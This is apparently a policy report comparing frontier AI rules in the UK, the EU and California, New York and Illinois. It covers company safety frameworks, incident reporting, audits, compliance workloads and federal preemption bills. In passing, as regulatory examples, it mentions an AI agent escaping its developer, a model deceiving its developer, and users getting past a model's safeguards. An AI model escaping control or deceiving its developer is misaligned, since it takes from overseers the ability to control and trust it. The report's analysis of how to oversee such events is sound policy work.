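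The UK's nearest thing to a frontier AI law is a possible addition to a cybersecurity bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that ministers will consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. This could fill a gap, because none of the four binding regimes clearly requires near misses to be reported. But the bill is about essential services such as hospitals and utilities. If only those services had to report, a hospital would have to tell the government about an AI agent that nearly reached its patient records, but a Californian developer would not have to report that its agent had escaped without doing damage.

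In his October speech, Narayan recalled that Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors, because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI has the opposite problem, since it has inspectors but no law for them to enforce. But if it had the power to fine developers, their engineers might talk less freely to its staff than they would to fellow researchers.

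### From Seoul to company frameworks

The British government also helped to spread company safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which the UK hosted with South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, that set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explained how the company would keep risks below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such frameworks in 2023, and the summit made publishing one an expectation for the industry.

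*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria were demanding for such a young industry, but a company that adopted the best commitment any of its peers had made on each one would have scored 54%. The scores measure only written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they promise.

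The commitments made no one responsible for enforcing them, and legislators have since adopted only some of their content. The state laws require a framework, but none requires a developer to promise to stop if it cannot make a model safe.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once the developer puts it in the framework. This helps the public as long as developers keep making the same promises, but they can most easily avoid breaking them by making them vaguer.

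Suppose a developer promises to test each of its five models for dangerous abilities every three months, which creates 20 deadlines a year. If it misses one in ten, it commits two violations and risks $2 million in fines. If it had promised only to test "regularly", it could run the same tests with almost no legal risk, but outsiders couldn't tell when it was late.

The fine alone is unlikely to change much, because a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Its lawyers may worry more about subpoenas, headlines and how a breach could be used as evidence in a lawsuit over an accident. They might therefore advise against copying a competitor's stronger commitment, even if the safety team already does what it requires.

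Companies used vague language in their frameworks before the law applied to them. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks attached phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major decisions, including whether to pause development. They also note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also act on their own for long periods. The ambiguity may have been an honest drafting mistake, but it gave OpenAI a defence that precise wording would not have.

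Some legal duties encourage developers to make specific commitments. California's list of required topics prevents developers from omitting their thresholds altogether, and New York will require more detail. In Illinois, auditors will have to state whether the developer has substantially complied. A developer that wants a clean audit therefore has reason to make promises an auditor can check, but it also has reason to choose promises that are easy to keep.

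### Changes to the frameworks since 2025

If enforcement leads companies to weaken their promises, the weakening should become more common as the law approaches and takes effect. The best-known changes to these promises do not follow that pattern closely.

| Date | Change | Status of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Not yet passed |
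| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows a security standard so that it no longer covers some sophisticated insiders | Not yet passed |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Passed, not yet signed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes its unilateral commitment to pause | In force |

The first two changes weakened commitments months before California had a law to enforce them. Competition is a simpler explanation for OpenAI's change, because its new clause explicitly refers to what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found that commitments had sometimes weakened without a clear justification and warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

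Google DeepMind strengthened its framework about two months after the EU published its Code of Practice, which covers the same risk and which Google has signed. The law may have encouraged Google DeepMind to make a firmer promise, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

Anthropic's change is the most important one. Its policy since 2023 had been to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it replaced this with a much narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated what it would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry, and promised regular public risk reports.

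Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards without government help. These reasons are plausible, but they were foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and a commitment to stop alone is only worth something if it holds when competitors keep going.

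The change came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which fits the theory that promises get weaker once they become enforceable. But Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and described its older policy, which contained the pause commitment, as voluntary, so breaking that commitment probably would not have led to a fine under SB 53. The statute defines a framework broadly, and the Attorney General might have argued that the older policy also counted, but Anthropic's stated reasons do not suggest that it feared this.

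The separate documents may be a clearer effect of the law than the missing pause. OpenAI also has a governance framework for the three state laws alongside its older safety framework. If companies put the legal minimum in one document and their more ambitious promises in another, those promises may never become enforceable. But a company that could not separate them might drop the ambitious promises entirely.

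Researchers could test the incentive by scoring the frameworks again in 2027 with the same 65 criteria. They would need to compare large frontier developers with companies that the state laws do not cover, since competition affects both groups. If scores fell by ten points among the covered companies and by two among the others, the laws could plausibly explain the difference. With only about a dozen frameworks to compare, a single company rewriting its framework could still determine the result.

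### The Code of Practice and Meta's refusal

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it has legal consequences. The AI Office can judge signatories against the Code's detailed measures, and the Commission can take their commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

One of those measures partly replaces the promise that Anthropic removed. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic has signed, so it is still committed to stopping in some circumstances, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act that underlies the commitment. The commitment is weakened because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the company must explain those criteria to the AI Office and justify its judgement in the report it sends before release.

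Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit, since the Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, including some that fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident.

Meta must still comply with the Act, and the Commission has warned that it may ask companies outside the Code for more information and more access to their models, because it will know less about how they comply. A large company with many lawyers may prefer handling those requests to meeting the Code's deadlines.

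Meta's refusal to sign the Code matters most where the Act is vague. If Meta did no risk assessment at all, the Commission could point to a clear breach. But if Meta took three weeks to report a hack, the Commission would have to prove that the Act required a report and that three weeks was an "undue delay". Each such dispute would take up a small office's time. If Meta benefited from refusing, the companies that signed would have reason to ask for a weaker Code at the next revision.

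Meta published a safety framework in February 2025, as it had promised at the Seoul AI summit. If it has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, California's SB 53 also requires it to have a framework, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework whether or not it signed the EU's Code of Practice.

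## Duplicated work, conflicting demands and the time of safety staff

A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice and falls under all three state laws will have to produce up to thirteen documents in 2028, even if it releases only one major model and has no incidents. Lawyers can write some of these alone, but others need the staff who test models for dangerous abilities. Critics of overlapping laws worry most about those staff members' time.

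| Text | Required by | Texts a year | Reuse | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Three states | 1, reviewed yearly | One text serves all three if it meets New York's level of detail | Safety staff and lawyers |
| Safety and security framework, with a yearly assessment of it | EU Code | 2 | The framework can share most of its text with the state version; the assessment is new | Safety staff and lawyers |
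| Transparency report, usually a model card | Three states | 1 | One text serves all three | Safety staff, checked by lawyers |
| Model Report | EU Code | 1 | Uses the same test results as the card, but needs much more writing | Mainly safety staff |
| Model Report update | EU Code | 1, six months later | Parts that are still accurate can stay | Mainly safety staff |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Three states | 4, each sent to three offices | One text can serve all three | Safety staff |
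| Disclosure statements | New York and Illinois | 2, though New York's is due only every second year | Nearly the same contents | Lawyers |
| Summary of the independent audit | Illinois | 1 | None | Lawyers, after auditors have questioned safety staff |

California and Illinois also require companies to notify safety employees of their rights and give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns, which lawyers and personnel staff can handle.

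### Writing once and filing several times

A developer can send the same summary of internal use to all three state offices on the same day, so the twelve filings due each year require only four summaries. California lets a developer set its own reasonable schedule, while a different schedule in New York needs the office's agreement, according to the New York State Senate's text of the act.

The frameworks can overlap too. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a single document that draws mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53 and existing company policies. An EU framework must also cover harmful manipulation and estimate when the company will have a model that passes its next risk threshold, but the state laws don't prevent a developer from publishing those parts as well. Some developers have still written a separate framework for the states, so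 part of this duplication is their own choice.

Turning a model card into a Model Report is harder. The card needs only summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outsiders. The safety chapter of the European Commission's Code requires the report to include a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, and a comparison of the model with and without its safeguards. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. A sensible developer would write the Model Report first and shorten it into the public model card.

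The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) limits repeated work by letting developers keep any part of an earlier risk assessment that is still appropriate and refer to information they have already sent to the AI Office. They can also skip the six-month update if the model has not changed or a more capable one will go on sale within a month.

The disclosure statements require no work from safety staff. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A listed company must name only owners of 50% or more, so many listed companies will have nobody to name.

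The fees are also modest. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that only a few companies may currently meet the thresholds, which would make each one's share larger. If a state's office cost $2 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $400,000.

### Publication and secrecy

The states require developers to publish information, but some of what developers know is dangerous to publish. For example, when a developer tests whether a model can help someone make a virus more infectious, the public needs to know the result, but the test's protocol could help an attacker.

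All three state laws deal with this by letting a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with federal or state law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the developer to describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. The developer in the virus example could publish the result and redact the protocol.

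The AI Office gets the Model Report, including the protocol, without redactions, except for material that national security laws require the developer to withhold. If the test used classified American information, the developer could leave that out of the AI Office's copy without breaking the Code. So the two duties are compatible, and the developer needs a public version of the report and a confidential one.

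Keeping two editions creates extra work because they have to agree. State law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer put the chance of a serious failure at 5% in the confidential report but called it negligible in the public card, the card could violate that law. Someone who understands the tests has to compare the two, because a lawyer alone may not notice that they differ.

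The redaction rules in the state laws protect "the frontier developer's trade secrets" but do not mention an outside evaluator's. If an evaluator's questions are valuable but harmless, no ground for redaction clearly covers them. This should rarely matter, since the card only has to describe the extent of the evaluator's involvement.

### When candour becomes evidence

A more serious conflict is between the duty to record failures and the penalties for them. A Code signatory must assess at least every twelve months whether it has followed its framework, and list any instances where it did not, with the reasons. California can penalize a developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its published framework. A developer that uses one framework for both regimes would therefore have to list its possible violations of Californian law to comply with the Code, and California's Attorney General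 could try to subpoena that list.

This is the milder kind of conflict because the developer can obey both rules. The developer might respond by recording fewer failures or describing them more vaguely. It might also keep separate frameworks, so that breaching the European one doesn't automatically breach the Californian one. This would give developers a legal reason to duplicate work.

The law firm Cooley warns of a similar danger in the Illinois audit, that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. For the public, guiding regulators is much of the reason for having an audit. But if lawyers sit in on every conversation between safety staff and auditors, the conversations will take longer and may reveal less.

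Urgent repairs could cause another conflict. When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety argument, the Code requires it to finish a new risk assessment and update the Model Report before releasing the change. Suppose users find a way past the model's safeguards on Monday and engineers have a fix by Tuesday. The better reading is that the discovery weakened the safety argument and the fix restores it, so the developer can release the fix at once and update the report within a reasonable time. Treating the fix itself as the change that undermined the argument would delay its release until the assessment and report were finished.

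### How the Illinois audit works

The developer chooses and pays its yearly auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the full versions of documents the developer has redacted. To protect this material, the developer may require auditors to read it on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions resolve most of the conflict between inspection and security, but they slow the audit.

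The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy and can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it on the usual grounds, so the auditor may have information that the Attorney General does not.

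Cooley expects the audit to involve complex judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work, while METR reads it as a check of procedure. The statute supports METR's reading, since the audit covers only compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. But procedure and substance are hard to separate in practice. If a framework promises "rigorous" tests for biological risk, an auditor cannot tell whether the developer kept its promise without judging the tests, which safety staff would have to explain.

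The auditor checks compliance with a section that does not include the duty to report incidents. An unreported incident would concern the auditor only if the developer had also broken its framework's commitments on responding to incidents.

The act contains no estimate of what an audit would cost. Six auditors each working 40 hours a week for ten weeks at $300 an hour would cost $720,000, about 0.14% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay only a little more than the audit would have cost. Later violations can cost $3 million each.

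A shortage of specialists may be a bigger problem than money. Auditing firms will need people who understand dangerous-capability tests, and many of these people work for developers, evaluators or governments. If an auditor hires some of them, it takes safety staff away from other work before the audit begins.

### What developers have said about staff time

There is little direct evidence that compliance takes time from safety work. Developers and their advisers have described the duties in general terms, without giving figures for the hours or staff involved.

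ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports that Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said the Illinois bill formalises several measures that leading labs already follow voluntarily. If so, labs would do much of the work without the law, and the extra burden is proving it to outsiders. But Fernandez supported the bill, so he had reason to make compliance sound easy.

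Law firms have the opposite incentive, because they sell help with compliance. ZwillGen advised that SB 53 "may require an overhaul" of existing policies on transparency and risk management. In *Compliance in a Global AI Market* (2025), Freshfields expects companies subject to both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act to need strategies that address the differences between the two laws. Both claims are plausible, but an overhaul happens once, so it does not show how much time the laws take in later years.

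In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), the expert group that Governor Newsom convened, called harmonisation across jurisdictions "critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers", but they did not measure those burdens. They thought states could work towards harmonisation while still trying new policies.

A developer could settle much of the question by publishing how its safety team divided its time before and after January 2026. The figures would need to separate testing, writing and answering lawyers, because time spent on legally required tests is still safety work.

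### The record from cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the field closest to AI in which officials have tried to measure overlapping rules. Congress ordered a review in 2022, and in September 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies, with seven more proposed. No company falls under all 45, but the count shows how many requirements can build up when agencies write rules separately. Checking every pair of the 45 for conflicts would take 990 comparisons, compared with six for the four binding regimes on frontier AI.

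In May 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the security rules four agencies set for state governments that handle their data. Between 49% and 79% of the rules with specific settings conflicted. For example, one agency might require an account to be locked after three failed logins, and another after five. A state can usually satisfy both by following the stricter rule, but someone still has to find each difference.

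The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, told Congress in 2025 that the banks' chief information security officers spend 30% to 50% of their time on compliance and dealing with examiners, and that their teams spend up to 70%. The banks were reporting their own burden, and their lobby was campaigning for lighter rules. The figures also cover all compliance work, so they do not show how much of it was duplicated or how much improved security.

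A wider consultation supports the same conclusion. The White House's national cyber director received 86 responses, from 11 of the 16 sectors that the government considers critical infrastructure, and summarised them in June 2024. Many respondents said that poorly aligned rules raised costs and harmed security. The consultation has a similar weakness, though, because companies that find the rules easy had little reason to respond.

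Bank examiners visit, ask for documents and return with more questions. In the three states, the Illinois audit is the only similar requirement for frontier developers, so a figure like 70% is a poor forecast for them. The AI Office's oversight could come closer to bank examination if it followed its information requests with regular inspections.

Attempts to reduce the overlap have been slow. The 2023 review recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, model deadlines and a common form. Congress had also ordered the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to write a single reporting rule for critical infrastructure. The agency published a draft in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. A 2024 Senate bill would have set up a committee to align federal cybersecurity rules, but that Congress ended without passing it. If legislators let AI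 rules multiply, aligning them later will probably take a long time too.

### An estimate in staff-weeks

Without measurements, a rough estimate can still show which assumptions matter. Suppose our developer has 100 people who test models and assess their risks, each working 46 weeks a year. The figures below are guesses, and they cover writing, checking and answering questions but not the tests themselves.

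| Work | Safety staff-weeks a year | Of which repeats other work |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and the yearly assessment | 10 | 3 |
| Model card, beyond what the company would publish anyway | 4 | 0 |
| EU Model Report | 24 | 6 |
| Six-month update | 12 | 2 |
| Summaries of internal use | 12 | 2 |
| Disclosure statements | 0 | 0 |
| Illinois audit | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 77 | 13 |

The team has 4,600 staff-weeks a year, so compliance takes 1.7% of its time and duplication takes 0.3%. If every guess is three times too low, compliance takes 5%. For a developer with a team of only 15, compliance takes 11% of staff time on the original guesses and a third if they are tripled.

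If these guesses are right, merging the three state laws into one would save only two of the thirteen weeks of repeated work. The other eleven come from the overlap between Europe and the United States. Dropping the audit would save fifteen weeks, but none of that work is duplicated.

Paperwork takes a larger share of staff time before each release than it does on average over the year. If twenty people test the new model for the Code's suggested minimum of 20 business days, they have 80 staff-weeks in total. The Model Report and the card need 28 staff-weeks. If the same people write them in the same month, when testing matters most, paperwork takes 35% of their time.

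Under the Code, a developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. If the developer can postpone half the work on the Model Report, the share falls to 20%. The critics' worry is therefore more reasonable for the weeks before a release than for the year as a whole.

### Hiring, new work and drafting by AI

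The calculation assumes a fixed team size, but the Code is also meant to affect staffing. Signatories' management must oversee the allocation of enough people, money, information and computing power to those responsible for systemic risk, and evaluation teams must have adequate staff and time. If paperwork left too few people to run the tests, the developer would be breaking the Code, which the head of safety could use to argue for more staff. Two extra hires would cover the 77 weeks.

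"Adequate" is vague, though, and the AI Office would find it hard to prove that a team of 80 should have been 90. Companies also can't always find qualified people quickly. The requirement helps most when a developer has the money to hire but has given safety a low priority.

Some of the required work is safety work that a developer might otherwise skip. The California legislature found that not all developers' voluntary reporting was consistent and sufficient, and Bommasani and colleagues described "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. A tester who has to state when the safety argument would no longer hold may notice a weakness in it. The law adds these hours to the staff's workload, but they shouldn't be counted as time taken from safety.

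AI can do part of the writing. Cooley's article on the Illinois audit carries a notice that AI may have helped generate it. Repeated work should be the easiest to give to AI, since the facts are already settled and only the format changes. If AI saved 80% of the weeks spent on repeated work and 25% of the rest, the total would fall from 77 weeks to about 51.

The remaining work is mostly checking, which is riskier to automate. A developer that asked a new model to draft its own safety report would rely on the model whose honesty the report is supposed to assess. An older model could write the draft, but a person who knows the tests would still have to compare it with the results, because the company can be liable for a materially misleading statement.

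## Proposals for joining the regimes up

Most of a developer's repeated work comes from the overlap between European and American rules, but most proposals for joining the regimes up cover only American laws. Congress could override the state laws, one regime could accept compliance with another, offices could share the reports they receive, or each legislature could fix its own law. A good proposal removes duplicated work and closes gaps without opening new ones. It also avoids making every regime depend on one definition or one agency, because a single mistake would then go uncorrected everywhere.

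### Executive Order 14365

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some of the states' broadband money. It repealed no state law, because a president cannot do that alone. Federal law preempts state law only when Congress passes a statute or an agency uses power that a statute gives it. The task force therefore has to convince a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute, and no federal statute covers frontier AI. A state can also keep its law and give up the broadband money.

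Two later moves have the same weakness. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which only Congress can enact. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about laws like Colorado's AI Act, Broadband Breakfast reports, though Colorado had already replaced that act. Under the statement, the commission would treat such a law as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. But in a policy statement an agency only tells companies how it reads the law, and courts need not agree.

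Colorado's retreat suggests that federal pressure can work without a court ruling. But if California gave up SB 53 in the same way, developers would save little work, and safety staff there would lose their whistleblower protection.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use. Trahan's office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing the laws from preempting them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the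 Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the wording could preempt all three.

The House draft bill would have sent incident reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. It would also have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed, into a ceiling, a limit that they may not. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, New York could require them within 48 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, said any such law "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

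The sponsors introduced a shorter bill on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face announced the breach of its systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The preemption clause has no end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A lawyer might still argue that duties already in force are not "new".

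The FRONTIER Act would remove most of the duplication among the states. A developer would send its incident reports, internal-use summaries and disclosure statement to one official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, praising the bill's uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

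Total work would probably rise, though. Merging the state laws would save about two staff-weeks a year on the earlier estimate, but the bill would also make the largest developers hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months. This goes further than the Illinois audit, which covers compliance.

### What the FRONTIER Act would cover

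The bill passes part of Steinhauser's test easily. It would require a report when someone steals a frontier model's weights or when a developer loses control of one, even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours if any of the models involved was above the compute threshold.

The bill also changes the test for a large developer to $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI over three years. That would cover well-funded laboratories that still earn too little to qualify under state law. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which no American state can do. The suspension would last 45 days at first, and the Secretary could then extend it with renewable 90-day orders.

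But the bill also opens a gap, because its duties apply only to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, while its ban on state rules protects anyone who builds an AI model. Illinois could not require a risk report on a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, and federal law would not require one either. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the gap would widen as algorithms improved.

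The second gap is temporary. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the preemption clause would apply immediately, because it gives no later starting date. The federal duty to publish a framework would not begin until 1 March 2028, and the system for receiving incident reports might not exist until 28 August 2027. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

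The bill would leave the country with one definition of an incident and one main office to receive reports. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too, and could sue developers for violations. Their involvement would help if the Under Secretary were understaffed or reluctant to act, but they would be applying the same flawed definition and would still miss the same incidents. A federal lawsuit would also pause any state lawsuit over the same violations, so a federal case pursued too cautiously could delay a strong state case.

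California could probably still bring a case like the one it brought against OpenAI in November, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws such as those on unfair competition and nuisance.

### A floor instead of a ceiling

On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary that calls for "floor preemption". According to Broadband Breakfast, the federal law would override state laws that protect people less and leave more protective ones in place. The difference matters most for future state laws.

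| State rule | Under the July bill | Under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day deadline for incident reports | Displaced | Displaced, because 72 hours is stricter |
| New York's 72-hour deadline, with its narrower definition | Displaced | Probably displaced, because the federal definition covers more |
| Illinois's annual audit | Displaced | Might survive, because it also covers transparency reports |
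| A future law covering models above 10^25 FLOP | Barred | Allowed |
| A future duty to report near misses | Barred | Allowed |
| California's whistleblower protection | Probably survives | Survives |

A federal floor would remove most of the duplication, since federal rules would replace state rules that nearly copy them. Developers would face extra work only where a state required more. States could also correct a federal mistake without waiting for Congress, so the country would depend less on one definition.

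Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who decides which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours, but only when someone has been injured. The state's deadline is shorter than the federal one, but its rule covers fewer incidents. A court might take years to decide which rule is more protective. If the Under Secretary decided instead, the states' freedom would depend on the agency whose mistakes they were supposed to correct. Congress could avoid much of this problem by listing the kinds of rule that states may add, such as shorter deadlines, lower thresholds and wider definitions.

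Supporters of a single national standard also object that each state could exceed a federal floor in a different way. Stricter reporting deadlines would add little work, but different audits or tests would cost much more. Congress might reasonably set a floor for incident reports that states could exceed, and a ceiling for audit methods.

### Anthropic's draft and the next Congress

Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, a judge would decide whether to block a model. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. If they found a catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. TechSpot reports that the department would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and that no other part of the federal government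 could suspend the model.

A judge is a useful check on an official who wants to punish a company for political reasons, but the government could act only after an evaluator had found the danger and lawyers had prepared a case. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards, which is safer if a model is already attacking other computers. Under both bills, an emergency order can come only through the Commerce Department, so a more worried agency could not overrule the department if it refused to act.

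Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's proposal would create a power to stop releases, which the state laws lack. Evaluators' findings would duplicate some of what developers already send to the EU, unless the US and the EU agreed to accept the same assessment. Anthropic says it has been promoting these ideas to federal and state lawmakers since June.

Congress is unlikely to pass any of this soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

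Democrats will then control the House. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that they disagreed over preemption in June, and they may find a floor easier to support. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party cannot wait until the 2028 election to deliver. But President Trump can veto a bill that leaves the states free to go further. The New York and Illinois laws will almost certainly take effect on 1 January with no federal law to replace them.

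### Substituted compliance

Under substituted compliance, one regime accepts compliance with another as meeting its own requirements. SB 53 already contains a limited version. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for incident reporting are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. Failing to meet that standard violates SB 53, so California can still punish the developer.

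This provision covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to write a framework and transparency report. The federal standard also does not have to require that California receive the incident reports. By designating such a standard, Cal OES could save a developer one short form but lose its own source of information. It should designate a federal standard only if it can get copies of the reports.

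The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would easily qualify as a substitute for California's duty, since they require faster reporting and cover more incidents. But if Congress passed the July text, it would preempt that duty, so no substitute would be needed.

OpenAI made a much broader proposal in August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53. In a letter to Governor Newsom, it asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

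The federal half of that proposal would have made SB 53 largely ineffective. CSIS reports that CAISI now has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. All five could have claimed to comply with SB 53 based on private testing, without publishing a framework or reporting an incident to California. The agreements are also voluntary, so a company would have met a binding duty through an arrangement it could leave.

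OpenAI had a better argument for the European half. The Code demands more than SB 53 in most respects, and the AI Office can enforce the Act that underlies it. Accepting the Code would also have addressed the transatlantic overlap. But signing the Code does not prove that a company follows it, and most of what a signatory writes under it stays confidential. Californians would have lost the public documents that are the main purpose of their law.

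A narrower exchange could keep most of the benefit. California could let a developer file a copy of its EU incident report instead of the state form, if the developer agreed to send Cal OES every serious incident report it filed with the EU. If OpenAI had chosen that option, California would have received its report on the Hugging Face breach, which the state's own definition did not require. Developers would still have to file the state form for events that only California covers, such as a model deceiving its developer. The legislature would have to change the law first, because the current provision mentions only federal standards.

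California could keep the right to withdraw its acceptance of European rules, since some Californians might object to relying on rules that European officials can rewrite. Cal OES must already withdraw its acceptance of a federal standard if that standard stops qualifying.

### A common form and shared files

A common form would take less work than any of these changes and would need little new law. The three states already ask for the same basic facts. One form could add the items the AI Office wants in a first report and a list of every other office that has received it, so each office would know who else might be investigating. LawAI notes that OpenAI has itself called for common global standards for incident reporting.

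Common deadlines would be harder to agree on. CSIS recommends deadlines that vary with the severity of the harm, as they already do under the EU's Code. The states could adopt a similar scale without adopting the EU's definition of an incident. Governments have good reason to share a form, which saves work, while keeping different triggers to catch different events.

Officials also need permission to exchange the information they receive. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, provided the other government has already agreed to an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Sharing is optional, so the AI Office can still decline. It is unclear whether a state emergency agency such as Cal OES would count as a foreign regulatory authority.

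Even with an arrangement, most of the information would go to California. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments. LawAI wants California to be able to share reports with other states that have equivalent confidentiality rules, and to send confidential alerts to developers that share a weakness, such as reliance on the same testing contractor. LawAI does not propose sharing with foreign governments either, but the legislature could add them at the same time.

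Separate agreements between every pair of governments would soon become unwieldy. A central database would need only one connection for each government, but anyone who broke into it could read everything. A sensible compromise would be a central index that records the date, developer and type of each incident, while the technical details stay with the office that received them.

Developers may object that they will write less candidly if more officials can read their reports. The index would reduce that problem because most offices would see only basic facts. A harder objection is that offices may shirk if they share reports. The governments could name a lead office for each incident and require it to send its findings to the other offices by a fixed date, so that they would notice if it stopped work.

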